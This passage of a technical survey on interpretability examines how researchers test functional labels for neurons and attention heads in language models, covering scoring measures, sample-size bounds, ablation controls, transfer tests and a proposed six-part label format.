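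These descriptions had scored well because GPT-4's predictions were checked on only ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will show that half of the label is wrong.

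The test by Huang and colleagues is strict in one respect, because they counted any activation above zero as a response. A description that is accurate for strong activations could have much lower recall when weak ones are included.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons as their descriptions suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, then replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They ran tests like this on groups of neurons with descriptions about numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than random ones, with numbers as the only exception. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect.

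This result means that anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour can't rely on descriptions of what triggers neurons to find the right ones. The descriptions may still be accurate, because they don't cover the neurons' effects.

### Scores that hide a bad label

Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all methods for scoring neuron labels compare the same two lists. One contains the neuron's activation on each input, and the other records whether each input fits the label. In their example, a neuron responds to pictures of two dogs and a cat but not to pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the right label is "pet".

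| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Overlap is the Jaccard index between the inputs that fit the label and those that activate the neuron. For a neuron that activates on pets, the label "dog" is too narrow but has the same precision as "pet", and "animal" is too broad but has the same recall, so only overlap identifies "pet" as the right label.

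Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks for 18 measures. They started with the correct label for a neuron and either removed a random half of the inputs that fitted it or added random inputs until there were twice as many. Both changes make the label worse, so a sound measure should give a lower score for nearly every neuron. The table shows the share of neurons for which each measure's score fell, averaged over several image and language models.

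| Measure | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |

Only five measures passed: F1, overlap, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Most of the others failed because they handle rare concepts badly. Suppose a neuron responds to 10 inputs out of 10,000, and a label covers those 10 and 10 wrong ones. The label's accuracy is 99.9%, because it is right about nearly all the inputs that leave the neuron inactive, but its F1 is only 0.67. AUC is the probability that a random input that activates the neuron fits the label better than a random one that leaves it inactive, with ties counting as half. In this example it is 0.9995, so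 the 10 wrong inputs barely lower it. The reversed form of AUC measures how often an input that fits the label activates the neuron more than one that doesn't. It fails the other check, which tests for labels that are too narrow.

The table also helps explain the results of Huang and colleagues. Correlation is a good measure when computed on all inputs but a poor one on a mixture of top and random inputs, which is what Bills and colleagues used. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that a measure can pass both checks and still be unreliable. For example, cosine similarity passes both, but adding a constant to every activation changes it a lot.

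A name from one task is more likely to be too narrow than too broad, because the neuron may also respond to things the task never includes. Precision is the wrong measure for detecting whether a name is too narrow, though it is the easiest to obtain because it requires only some inputs that fit the label.

### How much data a label needs

Even a sound measure can give the wrong answer on a small dataset. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) works out how wrong it can be. The paper treats labelling as machine learning in reverse, a search for a human concept that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches human labels, so the same statistical theory applies.

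Suppose that a researcher compares $|C|$ candidate labels on $n$ random inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured accuracy of every candidate is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy, and the winning label is at most $2r$ worse than the best candidate. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is 0.023.

For the reversed form of AUC, the bound also depends on how common the concept is. If a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs contain it, $r$ grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. For a concept found in one input per thousand, this raises $r$ from 0.023 to 0.73, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1. Getting back to 0.023 would take about 10 million inputs. These are worst-case limits, but this form of AUC was also among the least reliable measures for rare concepts when Yan and colleagues ran simulations. So was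 the share of a concept's inputs that activate the neuron, because so few inputs contain the concept. (They call this share recall, whereas Huang and colleagues call it precision.)

Accuracy had the smallest error in the simulations, but it fails both sanity checks, so a researcher could measure it precisely and still not notice a bad label.

Yan and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a neuron's label is stable. They resample the original dataset many times, with replacement, and label the neuron again on each new dataset. The neuron then gets the set of labels chosen most often. In their tests on an image model, this set had to include the label chosen in at least 95 of 100 runs.

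Neither method would have exposed the illusion in BERT, because the guarantees hold only if the inputs are a random sample of the text the label is supposed to cover. A million more Quora questions would make a researcher more certain about how neuron 221 behaves on Quora text, and resampling those questions would produce the same label about songs.

### Checking a label on new inputs

Another safeguard is to treat the first label as a hypothesis and test it on new inputs. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this for image models. They first select neurons with a clear preference, defined as a 99th-percentile activation more than ten times the median. For each neuron, they cluster the 20 images that activate it most and propose labels for each cluster, because a neuron may have several unrelated triggers. An image generator then creates new images from each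 label. The label's activation rate is the share of these images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original images did.

For one neuron, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for the first and 98% for the second, so only the second was kept.

In the image model ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for an earlier method. Part of this gain is automatic, because Ji and colleagues discard labels with a below-average activation rate and average the rest. Without the verification step, the average was 73%. The activation rate is also a form of precision, so a label that is too narrow can still score highly, as "dog" would for the pet neuron. The method is good at rejecting labels that are simply wrong, but it also needs a measure of recall. Huang and colleagues obtained one by searching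 a corpus for other text that activates the neuron.

### Knowledge neurons

Some neurons get their names from their effect on a task instead of their triggers. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the feed-forward neurons that BERT uses to complete facts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let $P(n)$ be the probability of the right answer when a neuron's activation is set to $n$, and let $\bar n$ be its normal activation. The neuron's score is

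$$\bar n \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar n)\, d\alpha = P(\bar n) - P(0).$$

The score therefore equals the probability lost by setting the neuron to zero, so it measures a task role. Dai and colleagues computed it for several wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored high on most of them. This left about four neurons per fact.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. They also responded to the fact in sentences from the web. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.4 on a sentence that called Dublin the capital, but −0.3 on one that only mentioned Dublin and Ireland together. This is good evidence that they respond to more than the two names.

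"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" does not show that the neurons it links to a fact are reserved for that fact. Its dataset has 27,738 facts with about four neurons each, or roughly 115,000 assignments. The BERT model has only 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so the average neuron would be assigned to at least three facts from this dataset alone. When Dai and colleagues erased one type of fact, they checked for side effects only on other types of fact, so their test would not reveal damage to grammar.

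*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu et al., 2024) applied the same search to grammar. It looked for neurons that help BERT choose between the singular "this" or "that" and the plural "these" or "those", and found one for each number. Both were in the upper layers, where the neurons for facts also tend to be. Setting the plural neuron to zero made "these" less likely, along with "two", "both" and "several", which the search had not included.

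It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that is more common with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. They object to the label "knowledge" for the same reason, and point out that suppressing the neurons rarely changes the model's answer. On grammar, suppression reversed at most 5.2% of the choices.

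Dai and colleagues expected the first pass of their search to pick up some neurons for grammar, and they varied the wording of their prompts to filter these out. They also wrote that the method would work for other types of knowledge, so its success on grammar doesn't contradict them.

The filter keeps neurons associated with whatever the prompts have in common, which was a fact in Dai and colleagues' prompts and a determiner and a noun in Niu and colleagues' 1,000 otherwise different sentences. The grammar result shows that finding a few influential neurons is weak evidence for a special store of knowledge, because the same search also finds such neurons for a grammatical pattern that few people would call a fact. Since the two sets of prompts shared different things, the result doesn't show that the neurons for facts also handle grammar. That would require testing the same neurons on both.

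### Are neurons easier to name than heads?

Neurons are in some ways easier to name than attention heads. All the scores above need one activation per input, which a neuron has and a head doesn't, so Oikarinen and colleagues leave heads out of their framework. A neuron's effect is also simpler to describe because $w_{\text{out}}$ never changes. A researcher can multiply it by the output matrix once to see which tokens it directly favours in any text, whereas the tokens a head directly favours depend on its input.

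It is harder to show that a neuron's label matters. GPT-2 XL has about 300,000 neurons but only 1,200 heads, and most neurons contribute very little alone. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the predicted way. Even in the first layer, where neurons had the clearest effects, they needed the best-matching 20%, more than a thousand neurons, to get 80% of the layer's effect.

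A neuron's fixed output direction is also a drawback when the neuron is polysemantic, because later layers need other neurons to tell its triggers apart. Even a complete list of its triggers and the correct output direction may therefore not explain what the neuron contributes in a particular sentence.

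## Tests of whether a name holds beyond the task

No single score can test an attention head's label the way F1 tests a neuron's, so researchers combine several kinds of experiment. A head can pass one and fail another. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four properties that studies of heads often treat as one:

- **Necessity:** removing the head makes the model worse at the task.
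- **Decodability:** a simple linear classifier can tell from the head's output which task or operation the prompt asks for.
- **Same-prompt repair:** if the researcher removes the head and then puts its normal output back at some positions in the same prompt, performance recovers.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** if the researcher copies the head's output from a prompt that asks for operation A into one that asks for operation B, the model performs A.

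Quirke calls these tests an evidence ladder, but a head can pass one and fail the next. A necessity test doesn't identify what the head contributes. A decodability test shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. A repair test shows where in the text the model depends on the head's output. Only a transfer test checks whether the output still has its supposed effect in a different context.

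### Clock times in Qwen

Quirke ran these tests on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts covered five families: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or even), dates and clock times. Factual questions were a sixth family, included for comparison. To score how selective a head was for a family, Quirke set the head's output to zero, measured how far the right answer's log-probability fell on that family, and subtracted the largest fall on any other family. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family, the five chosen heads were clearly selective as a group. A classifier identified the family from the five heads' outputs with 76–93% accuracy.

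Clock times in Qwen looked like an ideal case. One prompt might ask for the time three hours after 4:00, and its counterpart for the time three hours before 4:00. Removing the five heads lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats on these prompts and by at most 0.486 nats on any other family. Quirke then removed only head 0.0, the most selective of the five. Restoring its output at the question positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. So the model relies on this head while processing the question, when it would have to detect whether to add or subtract.

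Next, Quirke copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, making it 3.4 times as probable. When both prompts asked for the same operation, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose slightly more, by 1.338 nats, making it 3.8 times as probable. Impossible times, included as distractors, also became more probable. The head's output therefore carried a lot of general information about the source prompt, but the experiment gives no evidence that it carried an instruction to add.

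| Model and family | Head | Damage repaired from the question | Change in source answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |

Eight heads or groups of heads passed the first three tests, and none passed the fourth. In five, transfer left the source answer's log-probability almost unchanged or lowered it. In the other three, the controls changed it about as much as transfer did.

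Same-prompt repair can also correct a plausible name without any transfer. Head 23.12 was Qwen's most selective head for arithmetic, but restoring it at the question positions repaired only 2% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired all of it. The head seems to help produce the answer rather than choose the operation. In a larger check, ablating it lowered exact-answer accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10.0 points on other prompts, which would also make the name "arithmetic head" doubtful.

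### What a failed transfer leaves open

A failed transfer is informative only if the method would have detected a successful one. Quirke tested the method on states known to be reusable. In Qwen, injecting a function vector into a prompt that did not specify the task raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80%. When the prompt specified the opposite comparison, the same vector never changed the answer. The clock-time experiment is closer to the second case, because its target prompt already specifies subtraction.

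Quirke also trained a two-layer transformer three times to add and subtract while keeping only the last digit. In one of the three runs, the model stored the choice of operation in a compact state in the residual stream. Changing that state produced the other operation's answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random change of the same size. The other two runs formed no such state, so Quirke couldn't test the method on them. The successful run shows that changing a state in the residual stream can override an explicit instruction in a toy model, but it doesn't show whether changing a head's output can do the same in a large one.

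The study is also limited because Quirke ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, and most of the results for heads have no confidence intervals. Neurons or larger groups of heads could also carry the instruction. The study is good evidence that the first three properties don't imply the fourth, but it doesn't show that these models lack a transferable instruction to add.

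### Is transfer a fair demand on a head?

For many heads, patching the output into another prompt does not test the rule the head follows. Suppose name mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small follows a perfect copying rule. On a prompt whose answer is "Mary", it writes a vector that raises the logit of "Mary". Patching this vector into another prompt makes "Mary" more likely there too, but this transfers only the result of the rule. The rule itself is in the head's weights, which are the same for both prompts.

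*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a mechanism of this kind. The residual stream at the current token contains a pointer, which the head's QK circuit matches with an address at an earlier token. The OV circuit then copies a payload from that token. Patching the head's output moves only the payload, so testing the match requires changing the pointer or the address.

Researchers can change these parts separately. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a key patch recomputes one head's attention using keys from another run. Another patch keeps the attention weights as they are and replaces only the values that the head reads. If $v_j$ is the old value at position $j$ and $v'_j$ is the new one, the head's output at position $i$ changes by

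$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j).$$

If the label "copies the attended name" is correct, replacing the value for "Mary" with the value for "Anna" should make the head raise the logit of "Anna". A head that computes from its context can pass this test even though it stores nothing that carries over to other tasks.

Copying a head's output into another prompt is a fair test when the label implies that the head writes an instruction for later layers to carry out. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) suggests a possible example in Gemma 2 9B. After the model sees four sums whose answers are all one too high, certain heads may write a "+1" function that later layers apply. If so, copying their output into a different sum should also add one to the answer. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a control that suits such claims, in which the source prompt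 follows the same rule but contains entirely different tokens. Any benefit that survives can't depend on particular tokens.

Quirke's result therefore counts against the label "tells the model to add" for head 0.0, but not against a more modest description, such as "passes on context that the model needs to work out a time".

### Matched controls

An ablation effect also needs a comparison, because removing almost any head does some damage. Juli Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) makes this comparison in GPT-2 small. Each prompt listed four random words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang used 100 prompts to choose the five heads whose removal hurt performance most, and another 100 to measure the effect of removing them.

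On the new prompts, removing one of the five chosen heads lowered the correct word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. The average drop was 0.029 nats for five random heads and 0.051 nats for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind had an average drop as large as that of the chosen five.

The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is much weaker. Huang subtracted each head's effect on simple sums from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones, but about 8% of random draws had a difference at least as large as the chosen heads'. In a repeat with 500 prompts, the chosen heads' difference fell to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random draws matched or exceeded it. In the smaller DistilGPT2, however, the chosen heads beat the controls on specificity. Sums are a poor comparison task for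 GPT-2 small because it got none right even before ablation.

The chosen heads were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. The task is a standard example of induction, yet none of the five is among the induction heads in the IOI circuit (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9). One likely reason is that several induction heads can do the same job, so removing one has little effect, whereas later layers may depend on first-layer heads for almost everything. A researcher who named heads by their ablation effect alone could easily have called these five induction heads, though Huang doesn't claim that they perform induction.

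Huang also found a programming error that can invalidate an ablation. The model places the heads' outputs side by side and then mixes them with an output matrix. Code that tries to zero one head's output after the mixing removes part of every head's output. Effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods' lists of the top five heads had no head in common.

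### How many random heads are enough?

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) shows how misleading a single random control can be. In vision-language models, which answer questions about images, other researchers had identified "visual heads" by how much they attend to the part of the image that a question is about. Kadir and Sonntag varied three choices within that score: the kind of question, the collection of images, and the tokens whose attention counts. They used each of the resulting 12 versions to select the top 100 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B.

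Two random halves of the same data produced lists of 100 heads with 96–99 in common. Changing the images left a median of 84 in common, changing the kind of question left 55, and changing which tokens' attention counted left 49. A list of "the visual heads" therefore depends heavily on details of the score that a short name omits.

They then tested whether each set of heads was necessary by stopping the heads from attending to the image and measuring how much the probability of the right answer fell, minus the change for an image without the object in question. They also tested whether each set could steer the answer by forcing the heads to attend to one part of the image and checking whether the answer matched that part.

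Heads chosen by their attention from the question's tokens were more necessary than heads chosen by their attention from the prompt's last token. With questions such as "Find the truck", masking the chosen heads lowered the right answer's probability by about 0.12, while masking 250 random sets of heads from the same layers had an average effect of almost zero. Masking the 100 heads with the most overall attention to images had no measurable effect, so attending to the image isn't enough to make a head necessary.

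In the steering test, no chosen set did better than its random sets. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, while no chosen set scored above 0.18. The two earlier studies that Kadir and Sonntag examined each used just one random set, so either could have reached the opposite conclusion with a different draw. Kadir and Sonntag used the same strong steering as earlier work. A small trial suggested that some chosen sets might stand out under weaker steering.

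The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the chosen one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

With one random set, $p$ can't be lower than 0.5, however large the difference. The minimum falls to 0.048 with 20 sets and 0.004 with 250. This is a problem for labels of single heads. A head in GPT-2 small has only 11 others in its layer, so $p$ can't be lower than 1/12, or 0.083, with same-layer controls.

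### Changing the prompts around a head

Controls compare a head with other heads, but researchers can also compare a head with itself on altered prompts. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, made this comparison for heads that seemed to disambiguate words. The word before "lamb" indicates that it is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". Rivière and Trott looked for heads whose attention from "lamb" to the preceding word grew during training as the model got better at separating the two meanings. In Pythia 14M, the best candidates were heads 3.1 and 3.2.

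The clue always came just before the ambiguous word, so an ordinary previous token head would pass this test. Rivière and Trott checked three things:

- whether the head attends to the clue more than it attends to previous tokens in general;
- whether it still attends to the clue in "friendly sort of lamb";
- whether it attends to clues that are other parts of speech, such as the verb in "He swung the bat".

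In the 14M model, head 3.2 attended to the clue more than to previous tokens in general, but in "friendly sort of lamb" it mostly attended to "of". Head 3.1 still attended to "friendly" in that phrase. Neither head dealt reliably with other parts of speech, for which the model used almost entirely different heads. "Disambiguation head" would be too broad a name for either. In Pythia 410M, several heads did much better, and head 1.14 passed all three checks.

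The ablations gave the opposite ranking. Rivière and Trott measured how well the distances between a model's representations matched human ratings of how related two uses of a word are. In the 14M model, disabling the candidates' attention removed about 21 percentage points more of this match than disabling other heads in the same layer. In the 410M model, the difference was tiny and disappeared in the best-performing layer. The heads whose attention best fits a broad label therefore seem to matter least, perhaps because several of them do the same job.

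Two more checks would make the label more secure. Rivière and Trott ran their ablations only on the original sentences, because they had no human ratings for the altered ones, and they note that they didn't test unambiguous words. If head 1.14 attends just as strongly to "marinated" from an unambiguous word like "pork", "modifier head" would be a better name.

### Reading the operation from the weights

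All these tests depend on a choice of prompts. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, avoid that choice by reading operations from the OV circuit. For each head they compute

$$M = E\,W_{OV}\,W_U$$

which is the kind of matrix that McDougall and colleagues used to check copy suppression, except that $E$ here holds each token's vector as it enters the model. The row for a token shows which logits the head raises when it reads that token. Elhelo and Geva do this for every head and for 20 relations, such as country to capital.

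A head's score for a relation is the share of known pairs for which the right token is near the top of its row, usually in the top ten. If the right capital is in the top ten for 60 of 100 countries, such as "Paris" for "France", the score is 0.6. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 0.15. They chose this threshold by comparison with randomly initialised heads, so passing it is evidence of some ability, but a head can pass and still fail on most countries.

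They then checked the scores by running the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for most relations, heads with higher scores also raised the right token more on simple prompts such as "This is a document about England" (correlations mostly above 0.6). In Pythia 12B, removing the heads for country to capital cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0% without lowering accuracy on other tasks, while removing random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95%. The heads for comparatives, such as "big" to "bigger", were less specific. Removing them cut accuracy on comparatives from 91% to 20%, but also cut it on other tasks from 92% to 63%.

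The method identified all the name movers and negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. It also found 25 other heads that copy or suppress names but aren't in the published circuit, and additional operations in every known head it examined.

### What the weights leave out

The matrix $M$ is computed as if each position held only its own token. By the middle layers, earlier heads have added information from other positions, and a head may read that information instead. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation between weights and behaviour fell from 0.67 to 0.36 once the head could attend to other tokens as usual. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares heads' weights in GPT-2 small, and this comparison also misses some of the connections that Wang and colleagues found by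 patching.

Elhelo and Geva leave out the QK circuit, so their method can't predict where a head will attend. Adding the QK weights helps only partly, because positions compete for attention. For example, in the four-layer model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one part of the query weights responds to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems". It usually affects the output only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, rather than "she" or "they", because those three words supply a matching key. It can also match "is" with an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence, which a label based on grammar wouldn't predict. The strongest previous token head in the same layer gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token.

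A third difficulty is that a head's matrices combine many directions. The rank of the QK matrix, the number of independent directions it can use, is at most the head's internal dimension (*SVD-Attention*, 2026), which is 64 in GPT-2 small. A short label may describe only one or two of these directions. Splitting the matrix into singular directions doesn't solve the problem, since one direction may mix several features and one feature may be spread over several directions, as Cho and colleagues warn. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives more weight to directions along which real activations vary. This is sensible, but it makes the result depend on a sample of text again.

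Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small transformers, one trained on Python code, one on romanised Japanese and one on English. Claude could do calculations on the weights but couldn't run the networks. In all 15 attempts, its list of induction heads included the one that Kundu had identified by running the model, but it also guessed every time that the training language was English. The weights were enough to identify the operation, but not the kind of text in which the head performs it. Claude also never found the strongest previous-token head in the Python model, because it assumed that such heads occur only in the first layer.

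### From accuracy to coverage

These methods make up for some of each other's weaknesses, and a researcher can apply them to a label in order:

1. **Predict new cases.** State which inputs the label applies to and what the head should do there, then test it on prompts that played no part in choosing the label.
2. **Sample the full distribution.** Record the head's behaviour at random positions in the training data, including those where the label doesn't apply.
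3. **Measure coverage.** Work out what share of the head's total effect the label accounts for.
4. **Intervene with matched controls.** Change the inputs that the label says matter, remove the head, and compare the effect with that of similar heads.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) provides a useful baseline for the second step. The baseline is a head's average behaviour for each type of token over a corpus, and the paper measures how far the head departs from it in a given text. The departure has two parts, one from unusual attention and one from unusual content at the attended tokens. Large departures point to passages worth reading closely, but only the random sample can show how common each behaviour is.

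In a hypothetical example, researchers call a head the "unit head" because, after "The first leg is 40 km and the second is 25", it attends to "km" and raises that token's logit. They sample 100,000 positions from the training data. A simple rule that doesn't use the head's attention finds 500 positions where a number follows an earlier quantity with a unit. The head does what the label predicts at 480 of them, so the label's accuracy is 96%.

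The next step is to remove the head at every position and measure how far the model's predictions change, using the KL divergence. This measure is never negative, so helpful and harmful effects can't cancel out.

| Positions (invented numbers) | Count | Average effect | Total effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label applies, head behaves as predicted | 480 | 0.625 | 300 | 30% |
| Label applies, head does something else | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 1% |
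| Label doesn't apply | 99,500 | 0.007 | 690 | 69% |
| All | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 100% |

The label's coverage is

$$\frac{300}{1{,}000} = 30\%.$$

Most of the head's total effect occurs at positions where the label doesn't apply, because they are 199 times as common as positions where it does. The head still looks specialized on prompts about distances, because its average effect is about 90 times as large where the label applies.

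Suppose the intervention also succeeds, so that replacing the value at "km" with the value for "miles" makes the head raise "miles" instead. Removing the head lowers the right unit's log-probability by 0.6 nats, while removing any of the other 31 heads in its layer lowers it by at most 0.05, which gives a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03. This is good evidence that the label is right about those 480 positions, but its coverage is still 30%.

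Coverage, like accuracy, depends on how researchers measure it. The 30% figure includes the head's whole effect at those positions, even any part that the label doesn't describe. The test on head 10.7 was stricter because it removed everything the head does except copy suppression. The kind of ablation can also change the measured coverage, as it did for the successor head.

The other 69% may have a pattern. If the head also repeats currency symbols and percent signs, a broader label might cover most of its effect, but the researchers would have to test that label's accuracy from scratch. Until then, anyone who removes the "unit head" to stop the model from repeating units should expect about 70% of the change in the model's predictions to occur in text where the label doesn't apply.

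## How to word a functional name

The name "unit head" doesn't indicate that most of the head's effect occurs in other kinds of text. Researchers could first give a longer label that includes this, then use the short name.

### The parts of a full label

A full label has six parts:

- **Component:** the model, and the position of the head or neuron in it.
- **Trigger:** the inputs on which the component acts and, for a head, where it attends.
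- **Output:** what the component writes, and which predictions this makes more or less likely.
- **Scope:** the inputs on which researchers checked the label, and the metric they used.
- **Coverage:** the share of the component's total effect that the label accounts for.
- **Evidence:** the kinds of test behind the label.

Sharkey and colleagues write that a description can cover what activates a component (the trigger) or what happens afterwards (the output), and preferably both. For a head, the description of the trigger may also have to include what else is in the text, because tokens compete for the head's attention.

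What a head doesn't attend to can also determine its output. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 count the characters in a line. When head 0.1 doesn't attend to the previous line break at all, it writes a count of about 40. The estimate is sensible because the lack of attention implies that the line already has about eight tokens of about five characters each.

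A functional label should include the metric, because removing heads can lower one score while raising another. Han-yu Wang's study of writers and cancellers therefore describes the two roles as "defined for a model, task, and readout", where the readout is the score the researcher measures.

The direction of an effect matters too. Wang also ranked heads by the size of their ablation effect, ignoring its direction. On the threshold rules, the top 20 heads in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the divisibility rules, they included 16 of 27 writers and 1 of 13 cancellers, so "important for the task" could mean opposite things in the two lists.

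For the last part, Quirke asks researchers to "name the exact evidence they rest on", because a head can pass a necessity test and fail a transfer test. Sharkey and colleagues say a new description is only a hypothesis, and complain that researchers often present hypotheses as conclusions. They suggest stronger tests, such as using the description to predict unusual failures, or building a replacement part by hand and checking that the model behaves the same way.

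Researchers have measured coverage for only a few heads, including head 10.7 and the successor head. For most labels, the honest entry is "unknown".

### Three labels rewritten

"Name mover head" becomes:

> In GPT-2 small, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend from the end of an indirect-object sentence to the name that occurs only once, and raise that name's logit. This claim is limited to sentences from 15 templates, scored by the difference between two names' logits. Its coverage in ordinary text is unknown. The evidence is path patching and a check that the heads' OV circuits copy names.

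The short name suggests that these heads handle names wherever names occur, so the new wording states the kind of sentence. It also replaces "move" with the effect Wang and colleagues measured. The word "name" stays because they used names to find the heads. It may be too narrow, though, since most of the heads also raised the correct token's logit on repeated random tokens. The mover heads in GPT-2 Medium need their own label, which could mention colours as well as names.

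"Line-width head" becomes:

> One early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 has at least three behaviours. It attends from a line break to an earlier one and helps compute the line's width. It also attends between the pieces of a split word, and from the last three digits of a year to the first digit, for years from 1000 to 1986. This description applies to strong examples from varied text. It covers most of the examples that researchers browsed, but they did not measure the share. The evidence consists of attention patterns, clusters in the head's vectors and, for years, the head's weights and a test of different years.

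This label describes three behaviours instead of one, and it states an output only for line width because the outputs of the other two are less clear. "Line width" is still a good name for the first behaviour, but not for the whole head. Luger and colleagues suspect that a better way of dividing up attention layers would separate the three behaviours into units, and each unit could then have its own short name.

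"Copy suppression head" becomes:

> In GPT-2 small, when earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text, head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. This description applies to OpenWebText and, in a test of the head's weights, to most of the vocabulary. It accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions when the head keeps its real attention weights. The evidence comes from the weights and from an ablation that removed everything else the head does.

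The short name already describes an operation, so the first sentence mainly adds what triggers it. The words "given its real attention weights" are there because copy suppression doesn't fully explain how strongly the head attends in each case.

This label can have a wider scope than the name movers' label because its trigger is stated without reference to a task, and McDougall and colleagues checked it on text like the model's training data. The name movers might copy just as consistently in ordinary text, but their label shouldn't imply this until someone measures it. Neither label covers heads in other models.

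### Names borrowed from human cognition

Some names describe a kind of thinking instead of an operation. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for heads responsible for eight functions, including retrieval, mathematical calculation and inference. They had GPT-4o split reasoning questions into steps and assign one function to each. People then checked the results, which left 3,402 steps.

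While a model answered each step, Ma and colleagues recorded every head's output at the five most important tokens of the answer. They trained a classifier to predict the step's function from these outputs and selected the heads that contributed most to its predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 59 heads for calculation and 139 for inference.

The test of the selection was to mask the chosen heads and count how many answers stayed close to the originals. On retrieval steps in Llama 3.1 8B, only 8% of answers stayed close, compared with 85% after masking the same number of random heads, so the chosen heads clearly matter for these steps.

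It is less clear that the retrieval heads are specific to retrieval. On steps that required recalling stored knowledge, 38% of Llama's answers stayed close to the originals when Ma and colleagues masked the recall heads, but only 33% did when they masked the retrieval heads. In Qwen3 8B, the figures were 30% and 58%, which fits the labels. Results on a second measure of similarity fit the labels in both models. Masking the calculation heads cut Llama's accuracy on 100 maths problems from GSM8K from 82% to 38%. However, GSM8K was one of the five sources of the questions used to select the heads, so this result does little to show that the label applies more widely.

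In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on six models that process images as well as text. They trained a separate classifier for each head and function, and chose the 10% of heads with the most accurate classifiers. On their own dataset, masking these heads usually hurt performance far more than masking random ones. Results on other data were mixed. On 200 questions from another benchmark, OK-VQA, masking the heads for high-level vision cut accuracy from 54% to 7% in Qwen2.5-VL 3B. None of the other five models lost more than three percentage points, and two improved slightly.

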